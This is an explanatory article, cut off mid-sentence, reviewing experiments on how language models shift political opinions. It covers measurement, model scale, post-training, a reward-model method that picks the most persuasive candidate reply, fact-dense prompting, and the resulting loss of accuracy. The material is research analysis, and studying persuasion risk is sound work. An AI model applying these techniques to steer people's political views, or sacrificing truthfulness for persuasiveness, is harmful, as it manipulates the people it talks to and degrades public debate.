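# AI persuasion on entrenched political opinions, and the claim of AI mind control

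## How studies measure political persuasion

Political AI persuasion means using a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies, like the one behind ChatGPT) to change what people think about a policy, party or candidate. Researchers have run large experiments on it since 2024, and they broadly agree that a model can change opinions. Some conclude that making models bigger adds little persuasive power, while others expect better training to keep increasing it. The most worried foresee AI that could steer public opinion at will, which is sometimes called mind control. Sceptics reply that persuasive skill matters little if few people argue about politics with chatbots. Most of the evidence comes from randomised survey experiments.

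### A typical experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three such experiments in the UK for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, and their procedure is fairly typical of the other studies. A participant signs up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They pass a short writing test and read a consent form that mentions a possible conversation with an AI. The software picks a political issue at random, and the participant rates their agreement with a position on it from 0 to 100 and explains the rating in their own words.

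Chance decides what happens next. Some participants go to an AI persuader, which has instructions to argue for a fixed position. Others go to the control group, which has no persuasive conversation. The chat runs for at least two turns and at most ten; the average was seven turns and nine minutes. Then everybody rates the same position again, and the researchers compare the two groups:

persuasive effect = average final rating in the AI group − average final rating in the control group

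Suppose the AI group ends with an average of 54 on the 0-to-100 scale and the control group with 46. The persuasive effect is the difference, 8 percentage points (pp), where one percentage point is one step on the scale.

Studies compare people who saw a persuasive message with a control group because people seldom give the same rating twice, even when nothing has persuaded them. Somebody who answers 40 in a bad mood may answer 46 ten minutes later, and many people who began below 50 will drift upwards for this reason alone. Subtracting each person's first rating from their second would count this drift as persuasion, but the control group drifts too, so comparing the groups removes it. The first rating makes the estimate more precise and identifies who disagreed at the start, but it isn't essential. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*,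 Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 25,982 Americans for their opinion only once, after the message, and relied on random assignment to make the groups alike.

Differences in study design affect how headline figures compare. Some control groups do nothing, while others chat with an AI about a neutral topic, so that talking to a machine cannot by itself explain the result. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had their control group talk about autumn. Their persuader also argued against whatever each participant already believed, whereas in the UK experiments the AI's position was fixed in advance and many participants already agreed with it. Someone whose agreement starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can move only five points further toward the AI's position. The average effect across all participants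 can therefore be well below the average among initial opponents, meaning people who disagreed with the AI's position beforehand, however weakly.

Every estimate also carries sampling error, since a different draw of participants would have given a somewhat different answer. Researchers express this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If the range includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, and the result is not statistically significant. If ratings have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 25 points, comparing 500 people who talked to a model with 500 who did not gives an interval of about three points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to one point takes nearly 5,000 people in each group. Two models often differ by only a point or two,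 so small studies cannot rank them.

### Average shifts and changed sides

An effect of 10 points is an average, and quite different changes in individual opinions can produce it. In the invented example below, ten people rate a proposal to cap rents, with 50 as the line between opposing and supporting it. The example assumes that nobody's rating would have changed without the AI.

| Invented case | Before | After | Average shift | People who change sides |
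|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves a little | All ten at 30 | All ten at 40 | 10 points | 0 of 10 |
| A few people move a lot | All ten at 30 | Eight at 30, two at 80 | 10 points | 2 of 10 |
| Everyone moves a little, starting near the line | All ten at 45 | All ten at 55 | 10 points | 10 of 10 |

Someone trying to win a referendum cares about how many people change sides, which the average change in opinion doesn't show. That number also depends on how the change is distributed across people and how many of them started near the line between support and opposition. Even the full data can't show exactly whose opinions the AI changed, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the conversation. Researchers can instead compare the share of supporters in each group.

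Velez and colleagues measured persuasion in two ways. One openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They then treated one of their questions, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote, counting neutral answers as no, and found a shift of 21 percentage points in the share of people on the AI's side. Papers in this field call both kinds of figure "percentage points", although the first measures movement along a scale and the second measures a change in the share of people who take a position.

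A third measure of the same conversation's effect is 0.36 standard deviations, which is the shift in opinion divided by the spread of opinion among participants. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare studies whose scales have different lengths, but it makes the practical size of the shift harder to picture.

### Model scale, training and format

Researchers measure a model's scale, or size, by its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or by the amount of computation used to train it. The two usually rise together, but not always. Among the models in the UK experiments, Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and Qwen 1.5 14B has 14 billion, yet Llama took about twice the computation because its developer trained it on nearly four times as much text. Outsiders often have to guess the scale of commercial models. In the single-message study, researchers assumed 300 billion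 parameters for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, although unconfirmed reports suggested about 1.7 trillion. The main result held when they used larger estimates.

Sizes in that study start at 70 million parameters, so an ordinary axis would squash most of the models into one corner. Researchers use a logarithmic scale instead, on which each equal step multiplies the size by the same factor. This choice has caused a fair amount of confusion. Imagine that persuasive effect rises by 1 point for every tenfold increase in size:

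effect = a + 1 × log₁₀(size)

where a is a constant. Growing from 1 to 10 billion parameters then buys one point for 9 billion extra parameters. Growing from 10 to 100 billion buys one more point for 90 billion. On a logarithmic axis the result is a straight line going up. On an ordinary axis the same numbers bend over and look almost flat. Both pictures are correct, and what they show is diminishing returns: each further equal increase in size adds less than the one before. That is a weaker claim than a plateau, a level beyond which more size adds nothing. A straight line on a logarithmic axis never reaches a plateau, though climbing it gets ten times more expensive with every step. So part of the quarrel over scale is really about whether developers can go on multiplying by ten.

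The slopes also use different units. The single-message study gives its slope per unit of the natural logarithm of parameters, which is about a 2.7-fold increase in parameters. The conversation experiments give theirs per tenfold increase in computation. Multiplying the single-message figure by 2.3 gives the slope per tenfold increase in parameters, but the comparison is still between parameters and computation.

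The effect of a model's size on persuasion is also hard to separate from the effect of its training. Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection, then give it further training, called post-training, that shapes how it answers. Companies do post-training differently and mostly in secret, so when one commercial model is more persuasive than another, the difference may have nothing to do with size. In both studies, Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with this by giving the same post-training to models that anyone can download and alter. Post-training can also aim to make a model more persuasive. One tool for this is a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict which of several candidate replies will be most persuasive and selects it.

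The last variable is format. A static message is a fixed text, here 150 to 250 words long, that a person reads without replying, like a leaflet or a social media post. In a conversation, the person can object and the model can answer. Findings about how model size affects persuasion in one format may not hold for the other.

### What makes an opinion hard to move

People often say that AI can or cannot change "entrenched" views without defining the term. In a hypothetical study, three participants rate a proposal to abolish inheritance tax. Ann gives it 46, which makes her an initial opponent, but only just, and she has no strong feelings about it. Bob gives it an extreme rating of 3, but he first heard of the proposal this morning and would not be surprised to learn that he is wrong. Carol gives it 44. She has thought about the question for twenty years, belongs to a party that campaigns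 on it and is quite sure of her moderate view. Carol is probably the hardest of the three to persuade, even though her rating is almost the same as Ann's.

Psychologists have long treated the properties of an attitude as separate. DeMarree, Petty and colleagues (2020), in *Documenting Individual Differences in the Propensity to Hold Attitudes With Certainty*, distinguish an attitude's direction, its extremity (the distance from neutral) and the certainty with which a person holds it. A person can hold a near-neutral view firmly or an extreme one loosely. Petty, Siev and Briñol (2023), in *Attitude Strength*, call attitudes "strong" if they last, resist change and affect what people think and do. They list many properties that tend to accompany strength, including certainty, importance, moral basis and connection to identity. They conclude that these are best treated as distinct, since attempts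 to reduce them to one factor or a few clusters have produced no agreement. No single property is a safe guide to strength. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, describe earlier evidence as mixed on whether opinions held with more certainty are also more stable.

"Entrenched" describes views that people hold with certainty, tie to their identity or party, or have held for a long time. Carol's view fits that description, but not everyone below 50 has an entrenched view. The starting rating is the easiest thing to measure, and researchers who have only that can study opposition and extremity but not certainty. When Velez and colleagues tested whether strong opinions resisted persuasion, they measured strength as distance from the middle of the scale, which would class Bob's opinion as strong and Carol's as weak.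 Hackenburg and colleagues did ask participants in their later UK experiments how confident they were and how much the issue mattered to them, but they collected the answers to help the AI tailor its arguments.

The choice of topic can also keep entrenched opinions out of a study. Petty and colleagues say that many persuasion researchers have avoided subjects such as abortion because they assumed people's views would hardly change. Researchers in the AI experiments have picked milder topics for their own reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate public support for the first of the UK experiments so that ratings could move in either direction, and Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have settled views on it.

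### A human yardstick

A persuasive effect of 8 points is hard to interpret without a comparison, and the most useful one comes from television-style campaigning. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 professional advertisements from the 2016 US presidential election in 59 randomised experiments with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they showed each person in a representative sample either current campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement, then asked about the candidates.

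On average, an advertisement moved opinion of its target by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, in the direction its makers wanted. That is about 1.2 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.09, so the effect is small but probably real. The average effect on voting intention, measured as a share of people, was 0.7 percentage points, and its confidence interval includes zero. The researchers found little sign that the small average hid large effects on some groups. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, and attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. The largest weekly estimate was 0.432, according to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, a later list of corrections that leaves the conclusions unchanged. The estimates varied from week to week about as much as they would by chance.

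The comparison with AI needs some care because Coppock and colleagues tested short videos about two of the most famous people in the country, and measured what one more advertisement added in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. It is easier to persuade someone with a nine-minute argument about a policy they have seldom considered. The figure is a benchmark for one ordinary professional campaign advertisement, and doesn't show the most a skilled person could achieve in nine minutes of conversation.

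### Limits of survey experiments

Participants in all these studies are volunteers who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for money. The American sample for the single-message study leaned liberal, Democratic and female. Reweighting can correct for some of this, and when Hackenburg and colleagues weighted their UK sample to match the census on age, sex and education, the results barely changed. They argue that comparisons between treatments, such as one model against another, should carry over to the wider population better than the absolute size of an effect. That seems right, but weighting cannot correct for whatever makes some people willing to sign up for surveys.

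A bigger worry is that participants pay more attention than people would in ordinary life. In the advertising experiments, over 90% of the people who were sent an advertisement later reported having seen one, a rate no campaign could count on when people watch at home. AI experiments demand even more attention, since participants have to read a political argument and write back. As Velez and colleagues point out, these experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation takes place. They don't measure how often one would take place. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the UK experiments, likewise says in *How do AI models persuade?* that it is unclear how far people would engage in such long, fact-heavy discussions of their own accord. Researchers usually address this problem with field experiments, which reach people in conditions closer to ordinary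 life, but few of these have tested AI.

Finally, studies nearly always measure persuasion by what participants report about themselves minutes after the argument ends. Participants who have just heard one side of a question at length can often guess which way the researchers expect their answers to move, and may answer accordingly. It is also easier to report a higher number than to sign a petition or change one's vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites evidence from other fields that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour do not always correspond.

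## The case that bigger models gain little persuasive power

The main evidence that larger models are only slightly more persuasive comes from a single-message study that Hackenburg and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2025. On their reading, language models already write political messages about as persuasively as people do, and making the models a hundred times bigger may add only a point or so to the messages' persuasive effect.

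All the models in the study date from spring 2024 or earlier. Its "frontier" models, the most capable then on the market, were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from late 2025 persuade better than real campaign advertisements, which older models had only matched.

### How the study compared 24 models

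Twenty-two of the 24 models are free to download. They range from 70 million to 72 billion parameters and come from five families. A family is a set of models that one developer builds in several sizes, usually with a similar design and similar training text, so comparing models within a family isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different developers. The other two are the frontier models.

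Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten policy positions, for a total of 720. The positions included abolishing the electoral college, letting terminally ill patients end their lives, and requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for low-income Americans. The researchers took the positions, and one human-written message on each, from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, the messages had measurably shifted opinion, and the average Democrat and the average Republican both had room to move. The human-written messages are therefore a reasonable test for a model, though ten short texts by researchers are hardly the best that human writers can do.

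Participants were randomly assigned to read an AI message (75%), a human one (5%) or nothing (20%). Everybody then answered four questions about the policy on a 0-to-100 scale.

The downloadable models all received the same post-training, on just 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. A pilot with 2,325 people suggests that this limited training did not make them less persuasive. The researchers trained three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each on a different public dataset. They found no significant difference in persuasiveness among these three and the version that the model's developer, Meta, had trained at far greater expense.

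### What the fitted line predicts

The researchers preregistered their main analysis, which means that they recorded the plan in advance and could not pick a method afterwards because they liked its results. They found that persuasive effect rises in a straight line with the natural logarithm of size:

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(size ÷ average size)

A model of average size moves opinion by 5.77 percentage points. Doubling its size adds about 0.9 points (1.26 × ln 2), and a tenfold increase adds about 2.9 (1.26 × ln 10). The 95% confidence interval for the slope of 1.26 runs from 0.65 to 1.87, so the true gain from a tenfold increase could plausibly be as small as 1.5 points or as large as 4.3.

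The paper gives the average model size as 37.9 billion parameters, which is the ordinary mean of the 24 sizes. But the researchers also write that they centred the logarithm of size, and the mean of the logarithms corresponds to a model of about 6 billion parameters. The 5.77 points may therefore apply to a smaller model than the paper states. This doesn't affect comparisons between sizes, which depend only on the slope.

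The slope held up when the researchers allowed for differences between model families and when they dropped the smallest model, whose messages were often incoherent. It varied from issue to issue, and 1.26 is the average over ten topics.

A gain of 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in model size is small relative to its cost, since each further 2.9 points requires another tenfold increase. Someone who wants to spread propaganda across a country has little reason to pay for a larger model, because no model in the study was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages, and some small models were nearly as persuasive as the best. Hackenburg and colleagues treat this as a warning as much as a comfort, because it means more people can afford a persuasive model than policymakers may have assumed.

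The 2.9 points look bigger when compared with the average model's effect, since they equal half of it. The paper describes frontier models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller, which is hard to reconcile with the slope it reports.

A logarithmic line never levels off. If this one continued beyond the data, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be 2.9 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be 5.8 points more persuasive. The preregistered result supports only diminishing returns, so anyone who expects a plateau needs some further reason to think that the line flattens.

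Some other evidence suggests that gains in persuasion diminish as models grow, at least for fixed texts. In two of their UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message instead of chatting. Their figures imply that GPT-4o's messages moved opinion by about 7.2 points and GPT-4.5's by about 6.9, although GPT-4.5 took an estimated five times as much computation to train. The comparison is rough because the models were tested on different participants in separate experiments and their post-training differed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools earlier studies, also found no significant difference between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations. But it included only five, four and three studies of them, respectively, and its GPT-4 group included the small GPT-4o mini, so I consider the result weak evidence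 about size.

### Where the ceiling comes from

The claim that persuasion is approaching a limit comes from two further analyses, neither of which the researchers preregistered. In one, they tried other curves and found that the best fit was a log-logistic curve, which on a logarithmic axis starts flat, climbs steeply and then levels off towards a maximum. If that curve is right, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than a model with 300 billion, and one with 30 trillion would gain only 1.25 points.

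The evidence for the S shape over the straight line is modest. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two on AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity, the S-shaped curve scored better by about nine points, a fair margin. On BIC, a similar score with a heavier penalty for complexity, it scored better by less than two. When they left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the rest, the average error was 1.40 for the S-shaped curve and 1.47 for the straight line. They call the improvement over some of the alternatives undramatic, though it grows if the frontier models really have 1.7 trillion parameters. They also separately added terms to the main analysis that would let the line bend, and found no sign that it did.

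An S-shaped curve can also fit the data better than a straight line because of the smallest models. The curve is flat at both ends, and the smallest models wrote such poor messages that a flat start may suit them. An overall fit score doesn't show which end accounts for the better fit, and only the top end matters for a forecast. Saturating growth, another curve that levels off, fitted much worse than all the other curves.

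The data include only two models above 72 billion parameters, and the researchers had to guess their sizes. Both models also had their developers' own post-training instead of the 10,000 examples used for the other models. If that training made them less persuasive, the curve would flatten for reasons unrelated to size. The researchers think this is unlikely, because persuasion is close to other skills that companies want, such as argument and creative writing, and because both models wrote every message they were asked to. Their reasoning is sensible, but it can't rule out a difference of a point or two, which is about the size of the gains in dispute.

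The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. A power law, which has no maximum, fitted only slightly worse than the straight line, and the researchers estimate that under it future models would be perhaps as much as 5 points more persuasive. They add that the difference between 1 point and 5 can matter a great deal in an election.

### Coherence and staying on topic

The researchers also analysed why larger models did better. A message earned one mark each for being in legible English, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side, and they called the total, from 0 to 3, "task completion". Two of the researchers marked 200 messages by hand and agreed on 581 of 600 judgements. GPT-4, whose marks matched the human marks 96% of the time, then marked the whole set.

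Models with an average score of 2 or less had no persuasive effect, while those between 2.5 and 3 were much more persuasive. Larger models scored higher, and the two frontier models scored full marks. Once the researchers adjusted for the score, the link between size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. None of the other features they measured, including length, readability, and moral or emotional language, significantly predicted how persuasive a model was.

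If bigger models are more persuasive only because they write coherently and stay on topic, and the best models already do both perfectly, then making models even bigger would not make them more persuasive.

The weak step is the claim that larger models are more persuasive only because they write more coherently. Suppose that they also choose better evidence. The researchers measured coherence but not the quality of evidence. Adjusting for coherence would then also remove part of the benefit of better evidence, because the models that choose the best evidence would mostly be those with the highest coherence scores. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They did not randomly vary size or task completion while keeping the models otherwise identical, and they call task completion a "potential mediator", meaning a possible link in the causal chain from size to persuasion.

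The marking scheme also limits what full marks can show. A dull paragraph in favour of abolishing the electoral college gets 3 out of 3 if it is legible and on topic, the same score as the best 200 words ever written on the subject. A low score is a good explanation of why a 70-million-parameter model persuades nobody, but the scores don't separate one competent writer from another, and every future model of interest will be at least competent.

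A fairer test would compare only models that write competently, to see whether the larger ones still persuade more. The study includes a comparison close to this.

### The small model that kept up

The researchers compared each model directly with Claude 3 Opus, the more persuasive of the two frontier models. They found no significant difference between it and Qwen1.5-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model. Yet if Claude has 300 billion parameters, the fitted line predicts a gap of 1.26 × ln(300 ÷ 7), or about 4.7 points.

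One explanation is that persuasiveness levels off as models grow, which puts Claude below the line, as the ceiling argument requires. But the comparison was also rather imprecise. The study gave each of the 14 smallest models only about 350 readers, compared with roughly 2,400 for each frontier model. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, and using the researchers' estimate of the variation between messages, the margin of error on the difference between the two models would be a little over three points either way. A true gap of 4.7 points would then be statistically significant about four times in five.

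Five models in the study have between 6 and 7 billion parameters. If the study had a one-in-five chance of missing the gap between each of them and Claude, about one of the five would be expected to look no worse than Claude even if the line were exactly right. The researchers single out Qwen1.5-7B. Models of the same size also differ in how well their developers trained them, and the main analysis finds that models typically vary by about one point after allowing for size. A strong 7-billion-parameter model could therefore perform close to an ordinary frontier model even if size mattered on average.

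The result shows that a model small enough to run on modest equipment can come near the best commercial models of early 2024 at this task, which is useful to know for anyone worried about cheap propaganda. It doesn't show that the two are equally persuasive, since a non-significant difference is compatible with a real gap of a few points. It also does little to settle whether persuasiveness keeps rising as models get larger or levels off.

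### From diminishing returns to a ceiling

Talk of a ceiling began with Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), whose preprint *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* described an "imminent ceiling" for static messages. They acknowledged that the logarithmic line was not enough to establish a ceiling, and that not knowing why larger models persuade better was a key barrier to accepting one. They proposed task completion as the explanation, writing that it "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models.

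The published version is worded more cautiously than the preprint. It drops "log scaling law" from the title and adds a comparison of different curves. In the abstract, Hackenburg and colleagues say that further scaling "may not much increase" the persuasiveness of static messages, where the preprint had "will not". The main text still suggests that models "may soon reach an effective ceiling". That could mean only that further gains are too small or too expensive to pursue, which is much easier to defend than a claim that persuasiveness truly plateaus.

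Retellings tend to lose that distinction. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, announced that with a single political message "we may be hitting the ceiling." Its article reports the modest gains correctly, but then states as fact that frontier models did better only because they were more likely to write something legible and on target. By the end, it also drops the "may" and says, "If we know the ceiling, we can prepare."

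*The Persuasion Machine* (2026) is a Scaling Laws podcast interview with David Rand, one of the researchers behind the UK conversation experiments. Its online summary goes further, moving in one sentence from "only logarithmic increases in persuasiveness" to a "near-term ceiling on AI political influence". A logarithmic increase does not imply a ceiling, and political influence covers far more than the persuasiveness of one message.

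Hackenburg and colleagues expect their result to hold only for a single email, pamphlet, short article or social media post, written by a model with no training in persuasion and no information about the reader. They also think it plausible that larger models have persuasive abilities that don't show in a 200-word message. In the UK conversation experiments, a tenfold increase in training computation still added about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect.

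## The case that training and conversation keep raising persuasive power

That gain from size is one of the smaller gains in the UK experiments, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They conclude that AI will become more persuasive mainly through how people train and instruct it. If they are right, the slow improvement in single messages is a poor guide to how persuasive AI will become, because a 200-word text from an ordinary model leaves out most of what can make an AI persuasive.

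The three experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but this total includes repeat participation by some of the 42,357 individuals who took part. The newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, date from early 2025.

### What conversation adds

GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points further in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved it 3.6 points further. Hackenburg and colleagues express these gains as 41% and 52%. The 41% implies that GPT-4o's messages moved opinion by about 7.2 points, but the paper reports an effect of 6.1. With that figure, the gain would be 48%, and GPT-4.5's messages would be more persuasive than GPT-4o's. Conversation has a clear advantage with either figure. Part of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

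The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the back-and-forth, though. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while a 200-word message takes about one minute to read, so people who talked to the AI also saw more arguments. No group read a fixed text as long as a conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that conversation may benefit more from larger models than single messages do, but the slopes don't show whether this is true. Single messages gained about 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and conversations gained 1.6 per tenfold increase in computation. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes a hundred times the computation. If developers scale models this way, the single-message slope becomes about 1.5 points per tenfold increase in computation, almost the same as the slope for conversation.

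### Size against post-training

A tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3) among the downloadable models, which all received the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. It added only 0.3 points (95% interval −1.2 to 1.9) among models that kept their developers' own post-training. The 1.6-point figure comes from pooling both groups.

The result for the second group is weak evidence that size has stopped mattering. The interval includes 1.6 as well as zero. The group had only seven models, and the researchers had to rely on outside estimates of how much computation most of them took. A table in the supplement lists four times as much computation for GPT-4o as the main text does. The researchers also fitted a flexible curve that could have levelled off, but it didn't predict the results significantly better than a straight line. So these experiments,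 like the preregistered analysis of single messages, give no clear sign of a plateau.

The best evidence that post-training raises persuasive power comes from comparing the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which are thought to be the same size and to differ only in their post-training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, with an interval from 2.9 to 4.1. Without any extra training by the researchers, it moved opinion by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5, which took an estimated five times as much computation, moved opinion by 10.5 points, and Grok-3, which took an estimated twelve times as much, moved it by 9.1. On the fitted line, a hundredfold increase in computation adds only 3.2 points, so OpenAI seems to have gained more than that from seven months of work without making the model bigger.

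This comparison somewhat favors post-training because it sets the largest gap the researchers found between two versions of a model against the average gain from increasing model size. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed between the two versions, or whether the company could repeat the improvement. A single jump shows that post-training can matter a great deal, but it is weak evidence of a trend.

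### How the reward model picks replies

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade, which makes the cause of any improvement much clearer. Their most successful method used a reward model, which they built and applied as follows:

1. They took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, along with participants' opinions before and after.
2. They cut each conversation into growing pieces: the first turn, the first two turns, the first three, and so on.
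3. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a piece and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It also learned to predict the participant's next reply, whether they gave the latest message a thumbs-up, and how they rated the conversation. These extra tasks helped to stop it from memorising the examples.
4. In a new conversation, the persuader wrote 12 candidate replies to each message from the participant, or 20 in the third experiment.
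5. The reward model scored the candidates, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The persuader's own parameters stay the same throughout, so all of the improvement comes from choosing better among things it could already have written. Suppose that the persuasiveness of the 12 candidates follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and that the reward model's scores have a correlation of *r* with true persuasiveness. The expected gain from sending the top-scoring reply is then:

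gain = 1.63 × r × s

With 20 candidates, the figure rises only from 1.63 to 1.87, so writing more candidates helps less than using a better judge or more varied candidates. In these experiments, all the candidates for a reply followed the same instructions, which kept them fairly similar. The researchers think a reward model that could choose between different persuasive strategies would probably do better.

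The method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, which is the 51% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. This made the small model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and more persuasive than a Llama model that took fifty times as much computation but didn't use the method.

| Model | No persuasion training | Fine-tuned on successful conversations | With reward model |
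|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 | not tested | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | not tested | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | not tested | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | not tested | 12.7 |

*Persuasive effect in percentage points. The Llama results come from the second experiment and the others from the third.*

The reward model added 2.3 points on average to the two Llama models but only 0.6 to the commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from (a smaller *s* in the formula).

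In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". That description is generous, because the small model they tested only wrote the candidate replies. A version of GPT-4o, trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, chose between them at every turn. A small reward model might choose just as well, but the researchers didn't try one, so the claim that a system this persuasive could run on a laptop is still a reasonable guess.

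### Why copying successful conversations failed

Fine-tuning, the other method, changes the persuader's own parameters so that it imitates examples. The researchers discarded conversations with the weaker models, then predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue and personal characteristics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. Training on 9,270 of these added 0.3 points across the two Llama models, which was not statistically significant.

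Chance may explain the failure. Ratings drift even without persuasion, so many of the "successful" conversations were probably ordinary ones with people whose ratings would have changed anyway. A model trained to imitate those conversations learns little about persuasion. The reward model's data was equally noisy, but there was far more of it, and it included failures to compare with the successes.

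Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found almost the reverse. They trained a small Llama model in stages and had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training the model to favor the more persuasive argument in each pair added almost nothing.

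The two results conflict less than they seem to. Dalmiere and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with a version trained only on conspiracy websites, which they had done to stop the model from refusing requests. Some of the gain may have come from repairing damage done by that training. Their last stage also changed the model, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues used a judge to choose between finished replies. Finally, GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones in the Dalmiere study. Other experiments have found an effect so often that this result is odd, and I wouldn't put much weight on the study.

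### Facts as the active ingredient

The researchers also gave every persuader in the UK experiments a written prompt, usually drawn at random from eight versions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. The most successful was to concentrate on facts and evidence that the person was unlikely to know. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3.

Techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse. Telling stories and appealing to what other people think made no difference on average. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, reduced the effect by 0.8 points. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length before arguing, reduced it by 1.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may still work well for human persuaders, since people may find an AI less empathetic.

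To find out why the information prompt worked, the researchers had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, or its claim density. Two professional fact-checkers counted claims in 198 messages, and their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions in the experiments, and 75% among models with their developers' post-training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later found that claim density also predicts which human persuaders do best.

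The number of claims can't fully explain how persuasive a model is. In the third experiment, models that appealed to other people's opinions made 12 claims per conversation, compared with 4 under the basic prompt, yet they were 0.9 points less persuasive. Models that could mix all the strategies also made about 12 claims, but were 1.9 points more persuasive than with the basic prompt. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.3 points per claim, that accounts for roughly 0.35 of the 2.3 points it gained. The rest presumably came from things other than the number of claims, such as how relevant or surprising they were.

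The researchers also randomised the prompts and did not directly vary the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence probably changes a model's tone and the structure of its argument too. It is plausible that claims persuade people, and this fits older research on human persuasion, but these experiments can't reliably show how much persuasive effect each additional claim has.

### The loss of accuracy

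A version of GPT-4o that could search the web rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The more persuasive methods often lowered that share. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims counted as accurate with the information prompt, compared with 78% with the other prompts. That version's share was also 12.5 points lower than that of its less persuasive predecessor. Using the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

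False claims don't seem to be what made these models persuasive. Telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the instruction lowered its accuracy by only 2.5 points. Conditions with more inaccurate claims also weren't more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that false claims appear because a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of reliable ones.

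Persuasion and accuracy don't always trade off against each other, which gives developers a starting point for building a model that is both persuasive and truthful. Among the models with uniform post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 points without making the Llama models less persuasive. In the third experiment, the reward model made commercial models slightly more persuasive without significantly reducing their accuracy.

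### Every lever at once

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the best model, prompt, training and personal information would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. The estimated shift is larger among people who initially opposed the position. They didn't build such a system and test it on new participants.

The researchers trained a random forest, a statistical method that averages many decision trees, to predict opinion change from the features of each conversation, such as the model and the prompt. They picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how far those participants' opinions had actually moved compared with the control group. Each prediction came from a forest trained without that conversation, so a conversation could not be picked just because its participant happened to move a long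 way.

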